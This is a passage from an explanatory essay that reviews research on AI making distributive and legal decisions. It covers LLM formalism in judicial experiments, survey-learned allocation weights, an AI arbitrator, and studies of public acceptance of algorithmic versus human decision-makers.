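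Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on nearly 4,000 human decisions. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree's. In a version that included the coin toss, the trained models chose it more often than before training, but mostly in cases where the person had chosen something else. They also failed to choose it in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person did.

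*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two defensible options that served different values, such as a patient's autonomy and the fair use of scarce resources. All the models favoured fair use of resources most, choosing it in 57 to 70 percent of the dilemmas where it was an option. Within that category, they favoured what the researchers called equality more than giving priority to the patients in greatest need. That label is a little misleading, because the researchers defined equality mainly by whether very expensive treatments take too much of a limited budget.

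The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias", but they didn't give the models the same case with different decision-makers. The difference may instead come from the kinds of dilemma committees faced, since nearly all the cases about scarce resources went to them. A better test would change only the decision-maker in each case.

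### Whose answers count

A program that copies people's weights must copy those of a particular group. Freedman's respondents were online survey workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Han's human answers came mostly from the United States and Canada. Neither group consisted of people waiting for a kidney. Freedman and colleagues say that patients, donors and medical staff should take part in a real exercise, but that the best mix isn't obvious. They doubt, for example, that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

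The next problem is how to combine conflicting answers. Freedman's team repeated their simulation with scores in the same order but almost equal, ranging from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, because a tie-breaking rule depends almost entirely on the order of the scores. If 51 percent of people would favour younger patients and 49 percent older ones, a program can break almost every tie for the young, just as it would if 95 percent favoured them. A lottery weighted by the votes would give older patients a better chance, but choosing that method is another value judgement.

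It can't always be wrong for a majority to impose a loss on a minority, since legislatures do it whenever they pass a tax law. Requiring everyone's consent isn't neutral, because it lets anyone who likes the present arrangement block a change. If the town held the old permit, for example, it could refuse any plan worth less than 4 million to it.

A survey majority has a weaker claim than a legislature. Its members may know little about the people who will lose and don't have to listen to them. In Freedman's first survey, nine people said that a criminal record should count in allocating kidneys and four said that it shouldn't. This met the researchers' requirement that more people support using a fact than oppose it. They left criminal records out of the next stage only because more people had mentioned age and health. Had the survey results been slightly different, the opinions of a few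 online workers could have lowered former prisoners' chances of a transplant.

Legal limits on which factors may count would prevent some of this. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggests citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. An assembly could hear from older patients and former prisoners before deciding whether age or a criminal record should matter, and AI could show its members who would gain and lose under each rule. If the members still disagreed, they would need a voting rule, and Arrow's theorem would apply to that rule too.

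### Are political questions unsuited to algorithms?

The political philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues more broadly in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) that AI cannot take over politics because it is unable to do what politics requires, whatever we think it should be allowed to do. Algorithms work well when the goal is clear and the data are good. In politics, people disagree about the goal itself, and Innerarity thinks humans are especially good at handling this kind of question.

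The water plans support part of his argument. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether the authority should maximise the total or protect the side that does worst. If the authority used a survey to decide, people would just disagree about whom to survey and how to combine their answers instead.

But it doesn't follow that people are better at these questions. A language model can discuss an unclear goal, propose a compromise and make a good case for B, C or E. If there is a right answer about who should lose, a machine might find it as well as a council could, and if there isn't one, the council can't be better at finding it. Innerarity could reply that a council makes a goal its own by arguing about it and voting, whereas a machine only produces a recommendation. That is a plausible reason to want a council to decide, but it depends more on the council's authority and accountability than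 on its ability.

His description also doesn't fit every official decision. Writing the American kidney formula meant choosing between competing goals, but a clerk who uses it to rank two patients doesn't have to make that choice.

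## When a legal rule has already settled who wins

Much of a judge's work is like that of the clerk with the kidney formula. Suppose a state sets child support for one child at 20 percent of the net income of the parent who lives elsewhere. A parent who nets $4,000 a month owes $800, and would owe $1,000 if the rate were 25 percent. The legislature makes the distributive decision when it sets the rate, and the judge mainly has to find out what the parent earns.

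Most American states tell judges to divide a divorcing couple's property "equitably", which doesn't settle how much each spouse gets. Suppose a couple has $600,000, nearly all of it earned by one spouse while the other gave up a career to raise the children. The statute lists factors to consider, such as the length of the marriage and each spouse's earning power, but not how much each one counts. One judge might give the spouse who raised the children half and another might give 65 percent, a difference of $90,000.

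Lawyers call the child-support formula a rule, and a test such as "equitable" or "reasonable" a standard. A legislature decides how to weigh the parties' interests when it writes a rule, but leaves part of that decision to the judge when it writes a standard. The distinction isn't sharp, because somebody still has to decide whether a one-off bonus is income, and American judges can depart from the formula if they explain why the result would be unjust.

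A rule-based program can calculate child support. Dividing property requires weighing several factors, and software could learn the weights from past divorces. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that "computable standards" will be one of this age's contributions to law. But if courts made the software's output binding, the habits of earlier judges would become a rule that no legislature had voted for.

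The model's builders would make choices too. The New Digest's *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* describes building a model to mirror the US Supreme Court. A bigger model would have fitted the known cases better but might have done worse on new ones. The builders compared this trade-off to the choice between predictable, rigid rules and flexible, fuzzy standards, and chose a middle ground.

### A war-crimes appeal

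Formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or fairness in the case. Much of the evidence that language models are formalists comes from experiments that researchers first ran on real judges.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to each affirm or reverse a lower court's decision in an appeal based on a real case from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate of affirming differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's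 personal characteristics.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result from the judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had decided in much the same way. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

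The original study divided 31 judges among four versions, or about eight per version, so it could detect only large effects. A judge who gives little weight to a weak precedent isn't necessarily ignoring the law, but the effect of the defendant's character is harder to excuse.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and a more ordinary case, a claim about a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the same claim. The judges had to work out which state's law applied, which can determine how much an injured person receives because some states cap damages.

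A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, describes the experiment's design. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The court was in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming uses a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived. The file also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, so there were eight versions in all.

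In both studies, an error was any answer that differed from the one Klerman and Spamann considered legally correct. *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, gives these scores.

| Decision-maker | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
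| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges scored about 50 percent, roughly what coin-tossing would produce. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would get the same score, by being right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, and some judges may have done roughly that. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to use the South Dakota standard tended to decide by the place of the accident. It also reports some bias towards plaintiffs under both tests, but none towards the more sympathetic party. The 2021 version (Klerman and Spamann) reports that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

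Some of these departures may have been deliberate. A standard gives judges some leeway, and a judge in South Dakota could reasonably think that the place of the accident mattered most. That leeway can't explain the departures in Wyoming, where the rule is clear. In his 2026 lecture, Posner mentioned that the judges occasionally made factual and legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

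The experiment also can't show whether judges obey rules better than standards or just prefer the law of the place where something happened, because the rule always pointed to the place of the accident and the standard always pointed to the parties' home state. Descriptions of the original experiment had been public since 2021 and may have been in GPT-5's training data, though the question is simple enough that a current model would hardly need them to answer it.

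### Cases where law and fairness conflict

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) studies cases in which following the legal rule seems unfair. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against fairness, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

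Suppose a tenant gives notice two days late, and the lease lets the landlord keep the $3,000 deposit. A model given the first instruction would probably award the money to the landlord, and one given the second would probably award it to the tenant. Whoever writes the instruction would therefore decide most such cases in advance. A human judge might look for a compromise, such as a smaller deduction.

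Asking the models to give reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist. Posner and Saran had not managed this with GPT-4o alone. The models were still far more rigid than people. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar gap in contract disputes. When the other party faces real hardship, people sometimes waive their rights or share the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at balancing rules against other considerations.

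Other experiments suggest that some factors outside the law do influence models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed less of a halo effect than people, in which someone's prestige improves the general opinion of them. But the models showed more of the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because somebody has wronged them.

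Models also respond to the role they are playing. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors and collected 432,000 decisions. The political ideology Wu assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. A defendant's emotional appeal could backfire, because the simulated jurors sometimes read it as a sign of guilt. The models that ignored sympathy in the war-crimes case were acting as appeal judges, and they might behave quite differently if a lawyer told them to act as jurors.

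AI models' answers differ most when the law leaves a choice open. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer. Suppose a manufacturer has agreed to sell a bakery an oven for $100,000, and the bakery expects to gain $20,000 from the deal. Another buyer offers $150,000. The manufacturer could accept, pay the bakery $20,000 in damages and still be $30,000 ahead, and the bakery would be no worse off. In the basic version of the question, asked by someone who was not a lawyer, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time. Gemini Pro did so 71.3 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

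The money was the same each time, so the systems presumably differed in how much weight they gave to a promise in itself. If a court used one of them to apply a standard such as "good faith", its choice of supplier would also be a choice about how much weight to give promises.

AI has a more modest use in applying standards. Words such as "reasonable" often refer to what ordinary people, rather than judges, would think. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that most models' answers were closer to those of lay people than to those of legal professionals. A judge could use a model to check whether a contract term that seems obvious to lawyers would be obvious to a customer. The model's answer would be a prediction about opinion, and the judge would still have to decide what follows from it.

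### Whether formalism is a fault

Posner and Saran think human judges do well to depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also point out that GPT-4o decided as the students did, and that few people would prefer students to experienced judges.

The comparison with students is weak evidence. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial, spotting a liar or settling a case, and still be worse at following precedent. The judges in the war-crimes experiment treated two defendants with the same legal case differently because of facts that had no bearing on it, not to correct a bad rule. Other departures show even less wisdom, since research that Wills summarises has found that the order of the evidence can sway even judges.

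When a decision creates winners and losers, a judge's sympathy for one side can harm the other. If a judge likes a father and cuts his child support payments from $800 to $600 a month, the child's household loses $200 a month. The mother cannot challenge the judge's sympathy on appeal if the written reasons don't mention it, as they didn't in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment.

A better argument for departing from rules is that legislators cannot foresee every case. A father might spend $500 a month on flights to see a child whose mother has moved across the country, and a child support formula based only on income would not account for this. But the legislature can provide for such cases by letting judges depart from the formula and requiring them to explain why. Everyone can then see the exception, and a higher court can review it.

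Judges who must apply a law can still object to it. In a 2025 dialogue with Rapoport about Judge AI, Norton, chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, said she would "hold my nose and do it" if the law compelled a bad precedent. She might rule aloud instead of publishing an opinion, explain in a footnote that she disliked the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that a ruling may go badly for them and suggests that they settle. A language model could easily write the footnote, but it would need some standing with two hostile lawyers to get them to settle.

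Formalism seems to be a merit when the legislature has decided who gets what and allowed exceptions for unusual cases. But when the statute calls for an equitable result, a judge who ignores fairness is failing to follow the law. Reliability also has a drawback, because a model's mistake could recur in every court that uses it, whereas a human judge's mistake affects that judge's own cases.

### D'Amato's computer

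In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977) asked what would happen if the law left judges no discretion. D'Amato imagined that legal theorists had found a method for deciding even the hardest cases from existing law. A computer would hold all the statutes and precedents, and someone would type in the facts, which a jury would decide if the parties disputed them. The computer would then return a number, positive if the plaintiff wins and negative if the defendant wins. A score near 1 would mean the law is almost entirely on the plaintiff's side, and a score near 0 would mean the case is close.

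D'Amato proposed producing the number with a regression on past cases. Researchers would record the facts each court had treated as relevant and code the result as +1 if the plaintiff won or −1 if the defendant won. The computer would then work out which group of cases the new facts fitted better. A higher court could review any case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05. Lawyers could enter the facts they hoped to prove and learn the result before trial, so many hopeless cases would never begin.

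D'Amato wanted computers to start with procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law, the last of which Posner and Saran tested almost fifty years later. Parties spend a lot of money arguing about these issues, often because the side with the weaker case hopes to wear the other down. He thought most people would prefer a cheap and prompt answer to a perfect one. He considered criminal trials the worst place to begin, partly because a computer, unlike a jury, could not acquit someone in defiance of the law.

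The main drawback he identified was that the law would stop developing. His example comes from choice of law. In 1965, the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a case about a car accident in Nebraska in which everyone involved, including the insurer, was from Wisconsin. The old rule applied the law of the place where the accident happened, and Nebraska's law would probably have prevented the injured passenger from suing the driver. The court overturned a long line of precedents and applied Wisconsin law instead. A computer that had learned from those precedents would have ruled against the passenger.

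D'Amato replied that the legislature could change the rule and officials would then update the program. He added that a legislature changes the law for the future, while a court that changes it imposes a loss on someone who relied on the old version. The insurer, for example, may have charged lower premiums because of the Nebraska rule. This is a fair point, but legislatures are busy, and injured passengers would keep losing until somebody noticed. For such cases, he suggested that the computer produce a second score for how well the result fitted the state's public policy, and that a human court make the final decision on it.

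He was too confident that a computer would have no bias unless someone programmed it in. A regression on past outcomes can pick up the biases of past judges, even if the researchers leave out race and wealth, because other facts correlate with them. He also assumed that the machine always gives the same answer to the same facts. Language models are not quite that consistent, and the study of halo and victim effects found that results varied between runs.

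### Correlations and reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a machine would be undesirable as a judge even if it could predict exactly how a good judge would decide each case. Its answers would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which are not reasons for anyone to lose a case. A mother who loses custody is entitled to a decision based on her child's welfare, and an output that happens to match such a decision isn't enough.

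Rinker, a blogger, answers that lawyers also learn by reading what other lawyers wrote and then rearrange it to fit a new client's facts. Another answer comes from the war-crimes experiment, where the defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions and precedent had no detectable effect, yet the judges wrote about precedent and didn't mention character. If a legitimate decision must come from the reasons given for it, some human decisions are not legitimate either.

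Neither answer fully meets the objection. A judge who hides a motive has done something wrong, and colleagues can criticise the judge for it, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that a machine has no legal reasons at all. One can test part of this from outside by changing a single fact and seeing whether the decision changes. GPT-4o passed this test in the war-crimes case, because its decisions changed with the precedent but not with the defendant's character. Someone who insists that reasons require understanding will not accept this as proof, but the researchers used the same kind of evidence for the judges.

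The objection also matters less when a formula determines the result. If the formula sets the payment at 20 percent of $4,000, the formula is the reason for the $800 payment, and either parent can check the arithmetic without knowing how the machine did it. A 65 percent share of the property can't be checked this way, so the losing spouse has to trust that the length of the marriage and the lost career actually influenced the result.

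### Judges who use AI, and an AI arbitrator

Judges already use language models for parts of their work. Norton mentions colleagues who use them to summarise transcripts, build timelines and read up on unfamiliar areas of law, though many judges held off until they understood the risks. One risk is that a judge will learn something from a chatbot that the parties never get a chance to dispute. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes an event where the panel agreed that language models should not have the final say in a dispute. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, finds judges' current choice of tools unsatisfactory and proposes a secure system, run by the judiciary, for trying the best models.

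Drafting an opinion gives AI a larger role than research does. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes "simulated judgments", in which a language model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps control and takes responsibility. This should mostly save time when the judge is calculating child support. But a draft that divides property already contains a proposed share, and Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the share could depend heavily on how the judge worded the request.

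The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers disputes outside court, has built an AI arbitrator. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, is leading the work. According to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the system takes cases that the parties argue entirely on paper, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and a person is involved at every stage. It began with construction disputes. The AI analyses the claims and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award. This is decision support rather than delegation, as long as the arbitrator really does decide.

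The American Arbitration Association promises faster and much cheaper decisions. Time and cost are easy to measure, but they are weak evidence of whether the right side won. It would be more useful to know how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft, and whether the changes tend to favour builders or their customers.

Even if AI arbitrators had an excellent record, that would not show that courts could use AI to decide cases, because arbitration depends on consent. A builder and a customer who both want a quick answer can agree to an AI arbitrator, and either can refuse. A court has power over people who never agreed to it. It also usually explains its decisions in public and makes law for later cases, while an arbitrator's award is normally private and binds only the parties.

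In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests trying AI judges in minor cases if all the parties agree. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

It is easier for parties to agree to let a formalist machine decide a dispute before it begins, when neither knows which position it will be in. Once the dispute has begun, each side can guess whom the machine would favour. The party with the wording of the contract on its side will want the machine, and the party with the sympathetic story will want a person.

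But some parties do know which side they will be on. A lender that puts an AI arbitration clause in ten thousand loan contracts can expect to be enforcing them, and its borrowers can expect to be asking for leniency. If the arbitrator resembled GPT-4o, which almost never shared losses in cases of hardship, the clause would be worth a lot to the lender. Most borrowers would have agreed to it without reading the form they signed.

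## Whether people resist machine decisions

Researchers have to ask people whether they want machines to make decisions, or give them a choice with consequences, because borrowers who sign an arbitration clause without reading it have not shown that they want a machine to judge them. The results of this research conflict. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) found that most people chose an algorithm over a human stranger to divide money they had earned. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) found that nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to the idea of AI or robots taking decisions for politicians.

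Algorithm aversion means preferring a human decision-maker to an algorithm that performs as well or better. According to research cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), it tends to be stronger among older people, women and experts in the relevant field, and weaker among more educated people. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean rejecting a good algorithm after seeing it make a small mistake.

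The definition works well for forecasts. If a model predicts misconduct more accurately than a judge, a court that prefers the judge's forecasts will make more mistakes. But nobody can say whether an algorithm is better at choosing between Plan B and Plan C without first deciding how to compare the farmers' gains with the town's. A farmer who would rather have a person make that choice may not be rejecting a better answer. Studies of distributive decisions mostly measure whether people prefer humans or machines, and that preference may or may not be a mistake.

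### Four questions about the same decision

Suppose the river authority is considering letting a program choose the water plan. Before anyone knows the result, a researcher could ask the farmers whether they would prefer the program or the board to decide. After the program picks Plan C, the researcher could ask how satisfied they are. The researcher could also ask people who live elsewhere whether a program is a fair way to share water, and ask voters whether they would support a law allowing it.

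The four answers need not match. A farmer who thinks the town controls the board might choose the program and still resent getting only 3 million. A voter might consider the program fair but oppose the law because nobody could vote the program out. Describing all four answers as "acceptance of AI" makes the research look more contradictory than it is.

### Choosing who decides

Chugunova and Luhan's participants earned tokens, later worth cash, in three ways: through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros against the clock, and talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then paired the participants, showed them what both had earned, and asked each one whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice applied.

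The human was a stranger paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people had said how they would divide such earnings. For example, if one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, it let the first player keep them all about 76 percent of the time and split them equally about 22 percent of the time, in line with the survey answers. Participants knew about the survey but not these percentages.

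Participants made 1,152 choices and picked the algorithm in 64 percent of them. The researchers thought people might choose it to avoid a biased human, so in some sessions they revealed whether each person preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky. Even trivial groupings like this can lead people to favour their own side. People chose the algorithm about as often when a human might have favoured them (63 percent) as when a human might have favoured their partner (65 percent).

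In a laboratory experiment with 90 students in January 2020, more participants chose a person than a computer to divide their earnings. Sixty students worked in pairs and earned money by moving sliders on a screen to the exact middle. The computer then doubled one partner's earnings at random, which gave each pair a reason to disagree about how to divide the total. The other thirty students had each proposed a rule for dividing it, and the computer had drawn one of these rules. The workers did not know which rule had been drawn, but they could choose whether a person or a computer applied it. Thirty-three chose a person, who could switch to another rule after seeing the results, 11 chose a computer, which could not switch, and 16 had no preference strong enough to pay the ten-cent charge for choosing.

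Both experiments used real money and mostly young participants, but their algorithms differed. Chugunova and Luhan's algorithm drew on the views of hundreds of people and treated luck and effort differently. The computer in the slider experiment applied an unknown rule in every case, while the person could correct a result that looked wrong. The workers may have wanted someone who could make exceptions, and more of them might have chosen a more flexible machine.

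People also consider whether a human or a machine is more likely to favour them. When asked to imagine applying for a job, 77 percent of 119 people preferred a human manager to an AI system as the decision-maker, although on average they thought the AI would be more impartial. They thought the manager was more likely to give them the job. One explained that a machine would not take their charm into account.

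The same researchers then asked 369 people about jobs, layoffs, loans and university places, and told them that the human official had a bias. When the bias was in their favour, 63 percent chose the official over an impartial program, compared with 19 percent when it was against them and 37 percent when they did not know which way it went. An official who openly prefers applicants like you is much more likely to help you than a stranger who likes the same painter, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiment that used paintings.

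In *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (2025), Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. The researchers varied whether people read a short description of the human's expertise, the algorithm's data, both or neither.

A brief description of an algorithm can strongly affect people's opinion of it. *Do people like algorithms?*, a small preliminary study, found that about a third of people had a preference that brief information did not change, but a two-sentence account of the algorithm's data changed the preferences of many of the others. An agency should not rely much on opinions so easily reversed when judging whether the public would accept its software.

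### Judging the result

Chugunova and Luhan also asked participants to rate each division of the tokens on seven-point scales. People rated the humans' and the algorithm's decisions equally fair, but were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's. Most had preferred the algorithm when they had a choice, so asking people only beforehand or only afterwards would have been misleading.

Participants disliked losing tokens, whoever took them away, but they reacted most strongly to divisions that fit no consistent principle of fairness. They could tolerate a division based on a principle they did not share. The algorithm was more likely to produce inconsistent divisions because it turned the survey answers into probabilities. For example, it could split the tokens that one player had earned through effort but leave a coin-toss winner with everything. Someone who wanted equal shares would object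 to the coin-toss winner keeping everything, someone who wanted people to keep whatever they got would object to splitting the earned tokens, and someone who wanted to reward effort would object to both.

This is a fault in a simple program, and a newer system could avoid it by following and explaining a single principle. The fault also shows a danger in learning distributive weights from surveys. A program can accurately copy the public's answer to each question and still produce a combination of answers that hardly anyone in the survey would defend.

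BlueSky Education's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds* describes a University College Dublin experiment on unfair offers. A partner proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the participant 10. The participant could accept, or reject the offer and leave both with nothing. People who believed the partner was an AI were significantly more likely to accept. The researchers suggest that people may adjust to a partner they consider very logical, or may expect more fairness from another human.

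*We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes a series of experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, in which people gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as they did to punish unfair humans, even though an algorithm cannot feel the loss. They felt more strongly that justice had been done if the algorithm responded by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers.

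These findings are hard to reconcile, because giving up 10 cents so that somebody else loses 90 is also a way of paying to punish them. At the least, people are not always more lenient toward a machine. The effect of the machine's replies is a little worrying, since writing an apology into its software would cost a company much less than making fairer decisions.

People seem more forgiving of machines than of humans in loan decisions. Dolan (2026) reports in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* that observers were less outraged when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They became even more forgiving after reading how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data.

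Low outrage about a machine's decision is not always a good sign. The rejected applicants still don't get their loans, and if fewer people are angry on their behalf, the lender has less reason to change anything. Anger also doesn't show how people will behave. The farmers could be furious about Plan E and still be willing to accept it as binding, which political scientists call losers' consent.

### Whether the method seems fair

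People can also judge a method without having any stake in the result. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed 4,378 American parents in November 2021 about a school district that could not afford a tutor for every struggling student. The district was considering a model that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared this model with one of four existing methods: a school counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, a simple rule or a weighted lottery. All the methods took some account of family finances and school performance.

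Eighty-one percent of respondents considered the model fairer than the lottery, 61 percent considered it fairer than the simple rule, and 54 to 56 percent considered it fairer than counsellors and parents' requests. Many explained that a lottery could give a tutor to a student who didn't need one and miss a student who did. But these preferences were not strong. On a scale from 1 (the old method was definitely fairer) to 5 (the model was definitely fairer), the average was 3.57 against the lottery and between 3.07 and 3.17 against the other three.

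The averages also hide differences by education and politics in how people viewed parents' requests. Among parents with a college degree, 70 percent thought the model was fairer than letting parents ask for a tutor, compared with 40 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. The figures were 62 percent for liberals and 32 percent for conservatives. Johnson and Zhang had expected the opposite pattern for education, because schools tend to respond more to educated parents who push for their children, which, according to earlier research, puts less educated parents at a disadvantage.

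One explanation is that people consider which facts about a child a method can take into account. Some parents said an algorithm would miss things only a parent could see, while others liked it because its decision did not depend on who asked. This resembles the disagreement about formalism in judging. An impersonal rule protects people with less influence, but it leaves out facts that its designers did not include.

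Johnson and Zhang then told the parents about a flaw. The model had no grades from other districts, so it wrongly rated students who had moved often as low need and never recommended a tutor for them. These students often came from poorer families. Most of the parents who had called the model fairer now opposed using it. Opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children would be most at risk. A policy could therefore lose the support of the people it harms while others continue to support it.

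The parents had at least read what the model would predict and what kinds of information it would use. They might have been less favourable to a program whose workings they could not see.

Machine decisions have some support in health care too. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, call autonomous technology a compelling alternative to human decision-makers. Participants in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* appeared to support using AI this way, and the paper says that such support, if confirmed, would give the practice democratic legitimacy. That claim seems too strong, because survey participants have not had to defend their view to a patient who would move down the list.

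Approval can also depend on who benefits. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, studied the allocation of COVID-19 vaccines by algorithms and by people. How legitimate people found a decision depended partly on their trust in algorithmic systems and partly on which social group they favoured. Someone who wants teachers vaccinated first may be more willing to approve of any method that gives them priority.

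### Helping politicians or replacing them

Political decisions also involve representatives, whom voters choose and can remove. Pickering and colleagues surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. They asked how much people would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The table shows the average answers.

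| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Neither AI that helps politicians make decisions nor AI that replaces them was popular. Almost half the British respondents gave the lowest score even to AI that would only help. AI that helps still had more support than AI that replaces politicians, by 0.72 points in Britain and 0.27 in Japan. British graduates were more supportive than non-graduates of AI that helps politicians, but less supportive of AI that replaces them.

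In the survey, people in Japan with less trust in the government were less supportive of using AI either to help members of parliament or to replace them. In Britain, people with less trust were less supportive of AI that helps members of parliament, but trust had no clear relationship with support for replacing them. The survey therefore gives no support to the idea that people who distrust politicians are the most willing to replace them with AI. People who expect a government to govern badly may also expect it to choose and control its AI badly.

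Pickering and colleagues also discuss earlier research on what might change people's minds. In a British experiment by Horvath and others, people were more supportive of AI in public services if it was accurate and transparent and allowed appeals, and less supportive if private companies were involved. König found that people who value participation in politics were more sceptical of AI than those who mainly want government to be efficient. A machine that produced good results might satisfy those who want efficiency, but it would still take away the participation that the others value.

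The wording probably widened the gap between the two averages. The question about support described the decisions as "better", while the question about replacement mentioned robots. Neither specified which decisions were involved, so respondents might have imagined anything from updating benefit rates for inflation to declaring war. The survey is also two years old, and many more people have used AI since. It is still good evidence that people distinguished between the two uses, but weak evidence of how they would react to a particular proposal.

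### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the algorithm would replace. The table orders several of the results by the share of people who favoured the algorithm.

| Alternative to the algorithm | Favoured the algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A person who could change the agreed rule | 18% | Slider experiment |
| An experienced hiring manager | 23% | Job application question |
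| An official biased in one's favour | 37% | Questions about biased officials |
| A counsellor or parents' requests | 54–56% | Johnson and Zhang |
| A simple rule | 61% | Johnson and Zhang |
| An official with an unknown bias | 63% | Questions about biased officials |
| A stranger told to be fair | 64% | Chugunova and Luhan |
| An official biased against one | 81% | Questions about biased officials |
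| A weighted lottery | 81% | Johnson and Zhang |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some people said which method was fairer and others said which they would choose for themselves. In the slider experiment, people could also decline to choose. But even within a single study, support for the algorithm varied widely depending on what it was compared with. It rose from 37 to 81 percent when the official's bias changed direction, and from about 55 to 81 percent when a lottery replaced a counsellor. A claim such as "most people prefer humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

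The kind of task and the stakes also matter. Chugunova and Luhan cite research in which people were willing to hand analytical tasks to a machine but reluctant to hand over social ones. In the six-country study, most of the decisions involved serious risks, and people preferred humans. In the experiment with tokens, people preferred the algorithm, but 100 tokens were worth only 1 to 6 euros. The stakes may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and comparators. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, used a better design for testing the effect of stakes. They surveyed consumers about decisions with a range of stakes, and also looked at what happened when one decider was more accurate, faster or cheaper.

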